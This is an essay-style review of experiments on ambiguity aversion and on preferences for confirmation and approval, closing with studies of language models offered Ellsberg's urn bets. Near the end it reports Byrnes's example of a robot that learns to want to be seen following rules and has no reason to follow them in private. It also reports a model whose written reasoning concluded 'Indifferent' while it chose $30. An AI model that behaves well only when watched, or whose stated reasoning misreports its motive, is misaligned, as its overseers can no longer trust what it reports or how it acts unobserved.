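Some experiments count indifferent people as averse. Someone who thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn has no reason to prefer either urn, so she might pick the known one to break the tie. An experimenter can check for this by making the unknown urn pay slightly more. In the experiments that checked for a strict preference, the average share of people counted as averse was lower, at 51.2%.

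The share of subjects counted as ambiguity averse also depends on whether they have to avoid ambiguity in more than one comparison. Binmore and colleagues found each person's point of indifference for both of Ellsberg's pairs of bets. If they had used only the pair with bets on single colours, they would have counted 53%, 68% and 73% of the observations in their three versions of the experiment as strongly ambiguity averse. But many subjects who avoided the unknown odds in that pair didn't avoid them in the other.

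The *principle of insufficient reason*, which treats two events as equally likely if there is no reason to think otherwise, predicted best. About a third of the observations fell in the small region around its prediction, compared with about 6% if subjects had answered at random. The maxmin rule, applied to every possible mixture of cards, predicted very badly. In the model that fitted best, subjects start out close to neutral but err towards ambiguity aversion 20% of the time and away from it 10% of the time.

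### Losses and small chances

Ellsberg's urns offer a moderate chance of winning something. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) also tested losses and small chances, assigning each of 501 people to one of seven treatments.

Each person picked a colour before hearing anything about the bets. The ambiguous bet depended on whether a chip drawn from a bag of 100 was that colour. The bag held up to two colours in some treatments and up to ten in others, and nobody in the room knew the proportions. Because the subjects picked their own colours, the experimenters couldn't have filled the bag to make them lose. If a subject had no reason to favour any colour, the chance of drawing hers was one half with two colours and one tenth with ten. The alternative was a bet with the same chance, using a bag with known contents. Everyone received €20 at the start, so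 they had money to lose.

After choosing between the two bets, each subject compared the ambiguous bet with nine known chances, such as 25% to 65% in steps of five percentage points. Where she switched showed which known chance she considered as good as the ambiguous bet. Kocher and colleagues classed her as close to ambiguity-neutral if she switched at 50% (or 10%) or at the next step.

| Treatment | Chose the ambiguous bet | Close to neutral | Chose the ambiguous bet, among the rest |
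|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |
| 50% chance of winning €10, otherwise losing €10 | 34.2% | 82.4% | 37.5% |
| 90% chance of winning €10, otherwise losing €10 | 58.0% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise losing €10 | 67.1% | 81.2% | 84.6% |

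The top row shows the usual Ellsberg bet. Most people avoided the ambiguous version, but the result was only weakly significant (p = 0.076). With a 10% chance of a loss, 63.0% preferred the ambiguous bet. Across the four treatments with only gains or only losses, people showed no significant preference either way. In every treatment, most people were classed as close to neutral, but this group may include people with a slight aversion to ambiguity, because they could switch at the same point as people with none.

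The people who weren't close to neutral showed the *fourfold pattern*. They tended to avoid ambiguity when they had an even chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and to seek it when they had an even chance of a loss or a small chance of a gain. At the median, they treated the unknown even chance like a known 43% chance, whether of winning or losing, and the unknown one-in-ten chance like a known 15% chance. Treating an even chance as 43% makes a gain less attractive and a loss less frightening, while treating a one-in-ten chance as 15% has the opposite effect.

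The maxmin rule can't produce this pattern. A maxmin agent worries that an unknown chance of winning is low and that an unknown chance of losing is high, so she avoids the ambiguous bet in all four cases. The rule therefore predicts the wrong direction in two of the four, even for people who clearly respond to ambiguity.

The evidence for the pattern is still thin, since it comes from only 17 to 26 people in each of these treatments. The result for small losses is especially doubtful. Of the 73 people in that treatment, 25 weren't close to neutral, and only 7 of those chose the ambiguous bet. Of the other 48, 39 chose it, although we might have expected people who were really indifferent to divide more evenly.

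The treatments that combined gains and losses gave less consistent results. With a 90% chance of winning €10, for example, 58.0% of participants chose the ambiguous bet in the direct choice, but answers to the list of nine choices showed ambiguity aversion on average. This inconsistency matters because most investments can either gain or lose money.

### Payment schemes that hide aversion

These experiments may also miss some ambiguity aversion, because experimenters often ask for several choices and then pay for one at random, which can let subjects hedge.

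*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) tested for ambiguity aversion with two bags of two chips each. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a prize €0.20 smaller in exchange for known odds.

Suppose a subject chooses between the known bag and the unknown bag twice, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on blue, and a die decides which bet counts. Choosing the unknown bag both times gives her a 50% chance of winning €10.20 whichever colour comes out, because the die is equally likely to select either bet. Choosing the known bag both times gives her a 50% chance of winning €10. An ambiguity-averse person who considers the two choices together should therefore choose the unknown bag both times, as someone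 with no aversion would.

When subjects made a single choice that was sure to count, 50% chose the known bag. When they made one choice for each colour and a die determined which choice counted, only 28.7% chose the known bag both times if the die was rolled before they chose, and 25.3% if it was rolled after the draw. Versions with six choices gave similar figures. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as one combined bet.

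If subjects chose at random, about 50% would also pick the known bag once and 25% would pick it twice. But random choosers would choose all four combinations of bags equally often, and these subjects didn't. For example, 37 of the 87 people in the group with the early die roll chose the unknown bag twice, while only 9 chose the unknown bag for red and the known one for blue.

Many people therefore seem to have hedged even with the early die roll, though it gives a step-by-step maxmin agent no more of a hedge than a coin tossed before the draw. A smaller follow-up in 2020, with 215 people, found a weaker effect in the same direction. Strict aversion was about 11 percentage points lower when subjects made two choices (p = 0.093).

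This problem doesn't affect every experiment equally. Kocher and colleagues' subjects bet on the same colour throughout, so they couldn't hedge one colour against another by choosing the ambiguous bag repeatedly. They could still have hedged by picking that colour at random, as Raiffa suggested in 1961, but Baillon and colleagues found no sign that people do this. Binmore and colleagues removed the simplest way of hedging from the third version of their experiment and still found only modest aversion.

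Avoiding the problem altogether brings the share of strictly ambiguity-averse people to about half. The other half wouldn't give up even 20 cents for known odds, so any aversion they had must have been very weak.

### Fifty choices by the same person

A single choice reveals little about how someone usually handles unknown odds. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices. In each choice, a person divided a budget among three securities, each paying out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's single urn.

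An investor can avoid ambiguity here by buying equal amounts of the two securities with unknown odds, because the payoff is then the same in either of those two states. One subject did this almost every time, whatever the prices.

Dembo and colleagues scored how well each theory fitted each person by how much they would have to shrink her budgets to make her choices consistent with it. A score of 0.9 means she wasted up to 10% of her budget by the theory's standard. Nobody fitted expected utility perfectly, even when all three states were equally likely, and only 28.6% scored above 0.9.

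They then compared two alternatives. The first gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. The second requires people to act on a single distribution that gives each state a probability of 1/3, but not necessarily to maximise expected utility. The α rule fitted 42.9% of people better, the single distribution fitted 44.8% better, and the remaining 12% or so were tied. Using whichever theory fits each person better raises the share with scores above 0.9 to 50.0%.

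The best-fitting values of α were mostly just above ½, so these figures don't mean that 42.9% of people strongly dislike ambiguity. Some of the failures of expected utility also have causes other than unknown odds. In a matching experiment, 168 people knew that each of the three states had a probability of 1/3, and their choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those in the experiment with unknown odds.

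Subjects were paid for one of their 50 choices, picked at random, so they could in principle have hedged. But they saw the budgets one at a time and didn't know what prices would come next, so it was hard to coordinate their choices.

### Removing the person who knows

If people avoid bets with unknown odds because someone may have rigged them, they should mind less when nobody could have. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen tested the related idea that people avoid bets when someone else knows more than they do. In the usual experiment, that person could be the experimenter, who may know what is in the urn.

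Chen ran 16 sessions in Zurich with 418 participants. Each participant chose one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley. Each could then make an ambiguous bet on which symbol most of the others had chosen, or bet on heads or tails of a fair coin. The experimenter did not know the symbols in advance and had no control over them. In 14 of the 16 sessions, more people preferred the ambiguous bets than the fair coin.

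Participants in these sessions weren't rewarded for picking the best bet, so Chen ran five more in which they were. This time, the computer drew a ball from a virtual urn filled with the other participants' symbols. The ambiguous bets were again more popular. In one session of 30 people, 63% chose them.

The participants may have thought the odds were better than even, which could explain this apparent reversal of Ellsberg's result. In the original sessions, people tended to bet on the symbol they had chosen themselves. Suppose a woman who chose the heart thinks that each of 25 other people has a 60% chance of choosing it too. She should then be about 85% confident that most of them will, so she could prefer that bet to a fair coin without liking ambiguity. Chen accepts that the participants may have been slightly ambiguity averse and still preferred the bet because they thought the odds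 were good enough.

Oechssler and Roomets used an urn whose contents the experimenter didn't know, without making participants guess what other people were thinking. They asked students to hammer nails into a board without telling them why. The board became the back of a machine in which rubber balls bounced off the nails into black and white bags. The urn held 30 marbles. Nine were green, and the number of balls in each colour of bag determined how many of the other 21 were blue and how many were yellow.

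Each student made only one choice, between green and one of the other colours. A student who thought blue and yellow equally likely would expect 10.5 of each, so by betting on green she accepted a 30% chance of winning instead of 35%. Of the 121 students who chose before the machine ran, 45.5% bet on green, compared with 37.7% of a control group of 53, for whom the researchers had filled the urn in advance. The difference wasn't significant, and if suspicion of the researchers had led students to bet on green, the control group should have done so more often. Students who thought the experimenters could have manipulated the colours also didn't choose significantly differently from those who didn't.

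Chen objects that the instructions told students the machine was meant to make the urn unpredictable, which might have encouraged them to avoid the urn. This encouragement could have cancelled out the effect of a real reduction in suspicion, but the experiment provides no separate evidence that it did.

Together, these results make it unlikely that conscious suspicion explains most ambiguity aversion. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people avoid unknown odds out of habit, even where nobody can cheat. But if habit is the explanation, it must disappear when other participants set the odds, unless Chen's subjects thought they could guess what the others had chosen.

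### Monkeys and other apes

Studies of other species could help show whether ambiguity aversion depends on human culture, but experimenters can't describe the odds to a monkey. *The description–experience gap*, a review of decisions under uncertainty, points out that monkeys have to learn the odds from repeated outcomes, even when symbols represent those odds. A person in Ellsberg's experiment is told the known odds once and usually never learns the unknown ones.

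Many of the animal experiments test risk, where the animal has learned the odds, rather than ambiguity. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of gambling in animals and robots, describes one by McCoy and Platt in which rhesus macaques looked at one of two targets to get fruit juice. The safe target always gave 150 milliseconds of access to the juice, and the risky one gave either more or less, with the same average. The monkeys strongly preferred the risky target, and still preferred it when the chance of the larger reward fell from 50% to 30%, even though they then got less juice on average.

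Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that experiments in which the monkeys seek risk encourage it because the stakes are tiny, the gambles come in quick succession, and the animals learn the odds by experience. They expect the same conditions to make people and rats seek risk too. The monkeys' choices in these experiments therefore don't show a general love of gambling.

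The evidence on unknown options is more relevant. According to *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains*, macaques, gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans recognise that ambiguous options may be rewarding, and macaques tend to explore unknown options or look for information about them. Macaques have also chosen informative options when the information couldn't increase their later rewards, which suggests that they may want to reduce uncertainty for its own sake.

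These findings don't show whether macaques are ambiguity averse. An animal that expects to return to a food source has a good reason to try it once, even if it dislikes unknown odds, because it can use what it learns. We would have to remove that benefit to measure the animal's attitude to ambiguity. The findings do suggest that wanting to know and avoiding the unknown are different motives, since a macaque that looks for information will often have to approach the option it knows least about.

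### What the numbers can settle

A defender of ambiguity aversion can reply that the number of people who make a choice doesn't determine whether it is rational. If most people make a mistake in a probability puzzle, it is still a mistake. Likewise, the half of Baillon and colleagues' subjects who didn't pay for known odds might all have been wrong.

This is a fair reply to anyone who judges what is rational by how many people do it. It also means that the people who avoided ambiguity weren't irrational just because they were a minority in many treatments. But one rational agent who doesn't avoid ambiguity is enough to refute the claim that *every* rational agent does, and many of the people who didn't avoid it had a sensible reason. In Oechssler and Roomets's control group, 33 students bet against green, and 25 of them explained that the unknown colours were equally frequent or likely. Anyone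 defending the claim has to show what is wrong with that reasoning. Gilboa and colleagues would answer that equal probabilities are arbitrary when there is little evidence, but this is less convincing for an urn, where nothing distinguishes blue from yellow, than for a claim about cydophines.

The defender also relies on what people think, as Ellsberg did when he appealed to their choices after reflection. Chen cites a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 80% of subjects remained ambiguity averse after learning about the paradox. Oechssler and Roomets give a range of 51% to 78% for the same study. If these subjects' considered choices are evidence that ambiguity aversion is permissible, the other subjects' considered choices are evidence that neutrality is permissible too.

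Checking whether ambiguity-averse people are worse at something everyone agrees matters is a better test than counting how many of them there are. Chen describes a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy that used *compound lotteries*, in which one random draw determines the odds of another. People who were neutral to ambiguity could usually combine the two stages into a single probability, while people who were sensitive to it almost always failed to. A defender of the smooth model could say that the ambiguity-sensitive people understood the arithmetic but didn't want to treat a two-stage chance as equivalent to a simple one. That is plausible when the first stage is a matter of opinion, but harder to accept when both stages have known odds, because the agent then has all the information she was supposed to be missing.

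## Whether a preference for confirmation is rational

A preference for confirmation can be a preference for evidence that supports one's beliefs, for tests that are expected to confirm them, or for approval from other people, and these raise different issues. Such a preference might seem more likely than ambiguity aversion to be shared by every rational agent, because an agent needs accurate beliefs to get what it wants and confirmation looks like a sign that its beliefs are accurate.

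### Why a Bayesian can't expect to be confirmed

Take the earlier test that is 80% accurate, and an agent who gives some event a probability of 0.40. A positive result raises her probability to about 0.73, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.14. She expects a positive result with probability 0.44, so the average of her later beliefs is

0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40,

which is where she started. The same is true of any hypothesis H and any test. If the possible results are "yes" and "no", then

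P(yes) · P(H | yes) + P(no) · P(H | no) = P(H and yes) + P(H and no) = P(H).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because the test must give one result or the other. Yudkowsky calls this rule *conservation of expected evidence* in his essay of the same name. If the agent expected the test to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

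His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to many accused witches. If a woman fled after someone denounced her, her accusers said this proved her guilt. If she stayed, they said the devil had stopped her from leaving. But if fleeing is evidence of guilt, staying must be at least weak evidence of innocence.

A Bayesian can still expect the test to make her more certain, since it reduces her entropy on average, but she can't expect the extra certainty to favour the side she already believes.

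*Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* shows that if a hypothesis is true, the average later belief in it rises. If the event is going to happen, the test is positive 80% of the time, and the agent's belief will average about 0.61. If it isn't, her belief will average about 0.26. A bystander who knew that the event would happen could predict that the test would probably raise her belief. But the agent doesn't know this, so she has to weight the two cases by their probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives an average of 0.40, the same as her current belief.

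The rule limits how far her belief can rise on average, but not how often she gets a "yes". Suppose she is 90% sure of a hypothesis, and a test always returns "yes" if the hypothesis is true and returns "yes" half the time if it is false. She will get a "yes" 95% of the time. Each "yes" raises her belief only from 0.90 to about 0.95, while a "no" would lower it to 0. An agent that simply enjoyed getting a "yes" could choose tests like this one and have its belief confirmed nearly every time.

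An agent can have ordinary reasons to hope for a particular test result. If she will win a bet when the event happens, she hopes for a positive test. But if the event is an illness, she hopes for a negative test, even if she is fairly sure she is ill. Someone who wanted to be right for its own sake would at least partly wish for the bad news she had predicted. That preference is coherent, but it doesn't come from wanting to know the truth, because the test is equally informative whichever result she hopes for. Self-evidencing, in which an agent acts to make its model's predictions come true, is no exception to the rule, because once the agent has decided to act, its forecast should already include the effects of the action.

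### Testing the cases that should fit

An agent may still have a good reason to choose tests that look designed to confirm its hypothesis. The best-known example comes from an experiment the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. After each one, he said whether it fitted.

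Most people quickly guess something like "numbers increasing by 2". They try 6, 8, 10, hear that it fits, try a few more triples of the same kind, and become confident. But Wason's rule was "any increasing numbers". Every triple that increases by 2 also fits his rule, so these tests could never show them they were wrong. They needed to try a triple that didn't fit their guess, such as 2, 4, 7.

Wason took this as evidence that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that it is better described as a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases where one's hypothesis predicts a "yes". Such tests can still prove the hypothesis wrong. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", someone who guessed "increasing by 2" could have discovered her mistake by trying 1, 3, 5, which fits her guess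 but breaks his rule. A negative test, such as 2, 4, 7, could never have revealed it, because every triple that breaks her guess also breaks his rule.

We can measure the information from each test in bits. Suppose she thinks the rule is either "increasing by 2" or "any increasing numbers", with equal probability. Trying 2, 4, 7 settles the question and gives her 1 bit. If she is instead deciding between "increasing by 2" and "consecutive even numbers", 2, 4, 7 gives her 0 bits and 1, 3, 5 gives her 1 bit. Trying 6, 8, 10 gives her no information in either case because it fits all three rules.

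An inquirer usually doesn't know whether her hypothesis is too broad or too narrow. Klayman and Ha show that she can still work out which kind of test is more likely to prove her wrong if she has a rough idea of how common the phenomenon is. Suppose a doctor thinks that everyone with a certain gene gets a disease and nobody else does. She runs a positive test by examining someone with the gene and a negative test by examining someone without it. The table shows three possible populations of 1,000 people.

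| Have the disease | Have the gene | Have both | Positive test proves her wrong | Negative test proves her wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 40% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 3.1% |
| 800 | 800 | 780 | 2.5% | 10% |

In the first population, 20 people have the gene but not the disease, and 20 have the disease but not the gene. The first 20 are among the 50 people with the gene, while the other 20 are among the 950 without it, so exceptions are much easier to find with positive tests. In general, suppose the hypothesis picks out the right number of cases, a share p of the population, and each kind of exception makes up a share x of the population. A positive test then proves the hypothesis wrong with probability x/p, and a negative test does so with probability x/(1 − p). Positive tests are better whenever p is less than one half.

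The second population is like Wason's task. The gene guarantees the disease, but other people get it too, so only negative tests can reveal the mistake. In the third, the disease is so common that people without the gene are the smaller group, and exceptions are easier to find among them.

Klayman and Ha think that most real questions resemble the first case. People tend to investigate things that are fairly rare, such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of the population, and they don't usually take seriously a hypothesis that predicts far too many or too few cases. Increasing triples are rare too, at about one in six if the numbers come from a large range. Positive tests failed in Wason's experiment because "increasing by 2" covers a much smaller share of triples than that.

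The best test also depends on which kind of mistake would do more harm. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check on those she judged competent, which is a positive test. A health officer who fears missing cases of a dangerous infection should check people who were thought to be free of it.

A later version of Wason's task supports this reading. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept the same rule but labeled each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering "yes" or "no". People did far better, although they used even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each, and an example of a MED is also a negative test of the DAX rule. If people had mainly wanted to protect their first guess, it is hard to see why new labels would have helped so much.

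Some of what psychologists call confirmation bias is therefore a good strategy for any inquirer, whether or not it evolved. But positive tests are useful because they are often the most likely to prove the inquirer wrong, so an agent that uses them for this reason doesn't want confirmation. It should switch to negative tests in cases like the last two rows of the table. People often keep using positive tests in these cases, and Klayman and Ha accept that this leads to errors.

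### Feelings about open questions

People also have feelings about not knowing, apart from any use they have for the answer. *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* (Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, 2020) tries to explain attitudes to unknown odds by these feelings. In this theory, an *information gap* is a question that a person is aware of but can't answer for certain. She pays more attention to the question when it is more salient and when the answer matters more to her. A bet makes the answer matter more, so she thinks about the question more. That gives her a reason to avoid the bet if she finds the question unpleasant to think about, or to take it if she finds it pleasant.

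A simplified version of the model gives thinking about a question a value of

attention × (pleasantness of the possible answers − uncertainty).

Suppose a question has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a bet would raise an agent's attention to it from 0.1 to 0.3. If the question is about the colours of balls in an urn, which are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, the value falls from −0.1 to −0.3, and the bet has to offer her something extra to compensate. If it is about her favourite team and the answers have a pleasantness of 2, the value rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and she enjoys having the bet.

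In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, an agent is uncertain about the unknown urn's contents whichever urn she chooses. If she bets on the known urn, those contents matter less to her and she can stop thinking about them. This explanation also fits the finding that people value known and unknown bets much more similarly when they see each one separately, since the missing information then stands out less.

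Golman and colleagues tested the theory with 193 people at an arts festival in Pittsburgh. Each person had $25 and could bet some of it on one of two players from the local baseball team. Some people bet on which player would get more hits over the next four weeks, and others bet on which would strike out more. They chose how much to bet before a coin toss decided which player they were backing, so both groups had an even chance of winning. On average, people bet $19.82 on hits and $17.43 on strikeouts.

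This effect is small and was only marginally significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and sex. They also didn't find the larger difference they had expected among keener fans, who presumably enjoy thinking about hits more. The bets had known odds, so the experiment was about risk rather than ambiguity.

In their other experiment, which did involve ambiguity, they asked 418 Carnegie Mellon alumni to rank bets on a coin toss against bets on the university's future place in national rankings. One set of bets was about which of two highly ranked computer science programmes would do better, and the other was about which of two science departments, both near 40th place, would do worse. Most people were ambiguity averse about both, but 15.5% were more tolerant of ambiguity in the computer science bets and 8.6% in the others. Of the 35 people who were ambiguity averse in one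 case and ambiguity seeking in the other, 33 sought ambiguity in the computer science bets.

That is strong evidence that the subject of a bet affects some people's attitude to unknown odds. It is less clear that pleasantness is the reason. The instructions warned that the science departments were "in danger of falling out of the top 50", and those bets paid out for doing worse, so the wording may have put people off. The theory also leaves much unexplained. Golman and colleagues say they would need a further assumption about how people weigh probabilities to explain why people tend to seek ambiguity when the chance of winning is small.

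Even if the theory is right about people, it doesn't give every rational agent a reason to avoid ambiguity. The people it describes maximise expected utility, but their utility depends on what they believe and think about as well as on what happens to them. Their choices make sense given how they feel about open questions. An agent that felt nothing about open questions, or whose bets didn't affect its attention, would have no such reason to prefer the known urn. An agent that enjoyed wondering what an urn contained would prefer the unknown one.

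### News that can't be used

Pigeons will give up food for information they cannot use. A reader's comment on *Is there any scientific evidence that humans don’t like uncertainty?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an experiment by Stagner, Laude and Zentall (2012) in which pigeons chose between two options. After the first, one signal appeared 20% of the time and was always followed by food, and another appeared 80% of the time and was never followed by food. After the second, a signal also appeared, but the pigeon got food half the time whichever signal it was.

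The pigeons preferred the first option, although over 100 choices it would give them food about 20 times and the second would give them food about 50 times. The signal came after they had chosen, so they couldn't use it to get more food. A Bayesian who wanted only food would always take the second option.

The pigeons may have disliked not knowing, or they may have found the signal that always means food attractive in itself. A pigeon that only wanted its uncertainty resolved should value the signal for no food just as much, but its choice between the two options doesn't show whether it does.

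People also seem to care whether news is good or bad. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann (2017) in which people facing a risk of painful electric shocks generally preferred to have the risk resolved all at once rather than through a series of partial answers. But lottery players often like the draws to be spread out, perhaps because they enjoy imagining that they will win. A general dislike of uncertainty would make both groups want to know as soon as possible. A Bayesian who had no feelings about waiting and couldn't act on the news would be indifferent in both cases.

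Some people avoid news that they *could* use. Another comment on Gelman's post quotes a review in which Golman, David Hagmann and Loewenstein report that investors avoid looking at their portfolios when the market is down, and that people at risk of a serious illness often decline medical tests, even free ones. Managers often avoid hearing arguments against decisions they have provisionally made. The managers' habit is probably the closest to a wish for confirmation, and it can leave them with a bad decision that the arguments might have prevented.

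Avoiding news can be reasonable. A third reader suggests that investors who don't look at their portfolios may be afraid of selling in a panic. If so, they are protecting a good plan from a rash decision, and might look if they trusted themselves not to sell. This defense is harder to make for someone who declines a test for a treatable illness.

### Choosing the critic

Praise and confirmation usually go together, because most people think fairly well of themselves. The psychologist William Swann separated the two by studying people who think poorly of themselves. His *self-verification theory* holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is negative.

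Ashokkumar and Swann (2020), in *The Saboteur Within*, describe a 1992 experiment in which people thought aloud into a tape recorder while choosing whether to meet someone who had evaluated them favourably or unfavourably. People with a low opinion of themselves tended to like the favourable evaluation at first, then doubt it, and finally choose the critic. One of them explained that the critic "seems to know more about me".

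People had to think before they doubted the favourable evaluator. In related experiments, people who had to choose quickly, or rehearse a phone number while choosing, picked the favourable evaluator regardless of how they saw themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that people notice at once whether a comment is nice, but need longer to compare it with their view of themselves.

Critics objected that Swann's studies of depression had mostly used students with mildly negative self-views, and that people who were really depressed might want praise more. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, therefore used clinical interviews to identify people with major depression. They told each participant that two graduate students were writing personality profiles of them, and that there was time to read only one. Participants saw a positive summary of one profile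 and a negative summary of the other, then chose which profile to read. Of the depressed group, 82% chose the negative profile, compared with 64% of those with low self-esteem and 25% of those with high self-esteem.

Part of the preference for confirmation could be good reasoning. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she is socially awkward. She thinks anyone who evaluates her is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or someone who is guessing. By Bayes' rule, she should think there is a 60% chance that a person who calls her awkward is a good judge, but only a 34% chance that a person who calls her charming is one. If she wants to hear from whoever knows most, she should choose the critic. By the same reasoning, a woman who was sure of her charm should trust the admirer, and neither woman has to want confirmation to reason this way.

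Other results suggest a motive as well. Giesler and colleagues report that mildly depressed people were more likely to ask about their weaknesses after hearing something good about themselves than something bad, as if to restore their usual view. They might only have been checking a surprising compliment. Married people with negative self-views were also less committed to spouses who thought well of them, and checking explains this less well, because married people have had years to find out who is a good judge. People who were only dating preferred partners who thought well of them, even if their self-views were negative.

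Swann and his colleagues argue that confirmation makes life more predictable. People are easier to deal with if their expectations of us are realistic, and a stable view of ourselves helps us know how to act. Ashokkumar and Swann think evolution favoured this stability because it helped people get along and divide up work.

This is a good reason for an agent that lives among others and depends on what they expect. It doesn't apply to an agent that works alone, or to one that can easily revise its view of itself. Even for people, the motive can be harmful, since it can keep them with partners or employers who treat them badly. People with negative self-views were also upset by unfavourable feedback, even though they continued to ask for it.

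### Approval as a human reward

The simpler liking for approval appears much earlier in life. Ashokkumar and Swann cite studies in which babies of about five months preferred smiling faces and approving tones of voice, long before they could have formed a view of themselves to confirm.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this liking comes from a specific part of the human brain's reward system, which he calls *Approval Reward*. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he suggests that talking to someone feels good when they seem pleased with us and bad when they seem displeased, and that the reward then spreads to cases where we only imagine what they would think. He thinks this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. He traces the reward to certain groups of brain cells, but these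 are still hypothetical, so the behaviour is much better established than his explanation.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following the rules, which would give it no reason to follow them in private. To get something like pride, a programmer would have to build in a reward that depends on the robot's thoughts, and Byrnes points out that nobody yet knows how. Language models behave to some extent as if they cared about approval, but he attributes this to their imitation of humans. If he is right, they aren't an independent case of a mind arriving at the same motive.

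He also thinks that the usual theory of utility maximisers can't accommodate Approval Reward in a way that reproduces its effects in humans. This may be too strong, because Savage's outcomes can include anything. An agent could coherently want Zoe to be pleased, or want to do what she would approve of if she knew. But the axioms don't require it to want either, and an agent that enjoyed annoying Zoe would satisfy them just as well.

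Approval is still useful to any agent that needs other people's help. A shopkeeper with no interest in being liked would try to please her customers because they might otherwise go elsewhere. A reply in the discussion *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for* suggests that humans and other animals value many things, such as curiosity, for their own sake, while an ideal utility maximiser would pursue them only as means. Someone stranded alone on an island might build a neat shelter and feel proud imagining her friends admiring it. An agent that wanted approval only as a means would have reason to care how the shelter looked only if it expected visitors.

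## What follows for artificial agents

Language models let researchers offer Ellsberg's bets to agents that didn't evolve, although the models learned from text that people wrote. In two studies from 2026, most models chose the known odds, and did so more uniformly than people do. This would support the idea of a universal motive if the choices came from an attitude to ambiguity, but both experiments leave simpler explanations open.

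### What language models choose

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave the two-urn choice to several open models, most of them small. One urn held 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and the other 50 red and black balls in an unstated mixture. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options, and required the model to choose one. Most of the models picked the known urn almost every time. Olmo3-7B Instruct, which seemed neutral at first, mostly followed the order in which the options appeared.

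A general dislike of risk doesn't explain these choices. When the odds were stated, the model Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly by expected value, as long as it wrote out some reasoning first. It took a gamble when the average payoff was higher than the sure amount and refused it when the average was lower.

Tak and colleagues also tried to induce sadness in the models. They either prompted a model to act like a person who feels sad or used *activation steering*, which adds a pattern associated with sadness to the numbers inside the network while it runs. In Qwen3-4B, the prompt slightly increased the preference for the known urn, while steering reduced it, especially when the prize was large. Only the steering result matched a human experiment they cite, in which sadness made people less averse to ambiguity.

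The two methods pushed the choice in opposite directions, so it is hard to treat either result as showing how the model "feels" about unknown odds. The prompt may just lead the model to work out how a sad person would choose. Tak and colleagues give an example of the same method applied to fear, in which a model calculates that it should gamble but refuses because the user wants it to show fear.

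In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve older models, released between 2022 and 2024. They asked about bets on both colours, because expecting few red balls in the unknown urn could explain choosing the known urn for a bet on red, but not for both bets. They also gave the models a well-known puzzle in which four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are E and 7, because only they could break the rule, but people often choose the 4, which could only agree with it. The table shows how often each of the four largest models gave the usual human answer to the urns and the right answer to the cards, in 100 runs of each question.

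| Model | Chose the known urn for both colours | Turned over the right cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 24% |

In each of the 40 human experiments that Oechssler and Roomets surveyed, at most 93% of subjects were ambiguity-averse. But results from 100 runs of one model aren't directly comparable to results from 100 people, because they depend on the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. Bini and colleagues set it to 0.5. If a single word decides the answer, a model that would pick the known urn 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 picks it about 99% of the time at 0.5, so a fairly weak tendency can produce nearly identical answers across runs.

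### Reasoning, imitation or wording

Neither experiment gave the model an option for indifference, and both urns offered the same prize. As in some of the experiments on people, an ambiguity-neutral agent could therefore look ambiguity averse only because of how it breaks ties, for example by favouring the option with the fuller description. A model that chose a $30 prize from the known urn over a $30.60 prize from the unknown one would show a strict preference for the known urn.

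The reasoning that a model writes before it answers doesn't always reflect its motive. Tak and colleagues give an example in which a model had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It wrote at length about whether an AI can prefer anything, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

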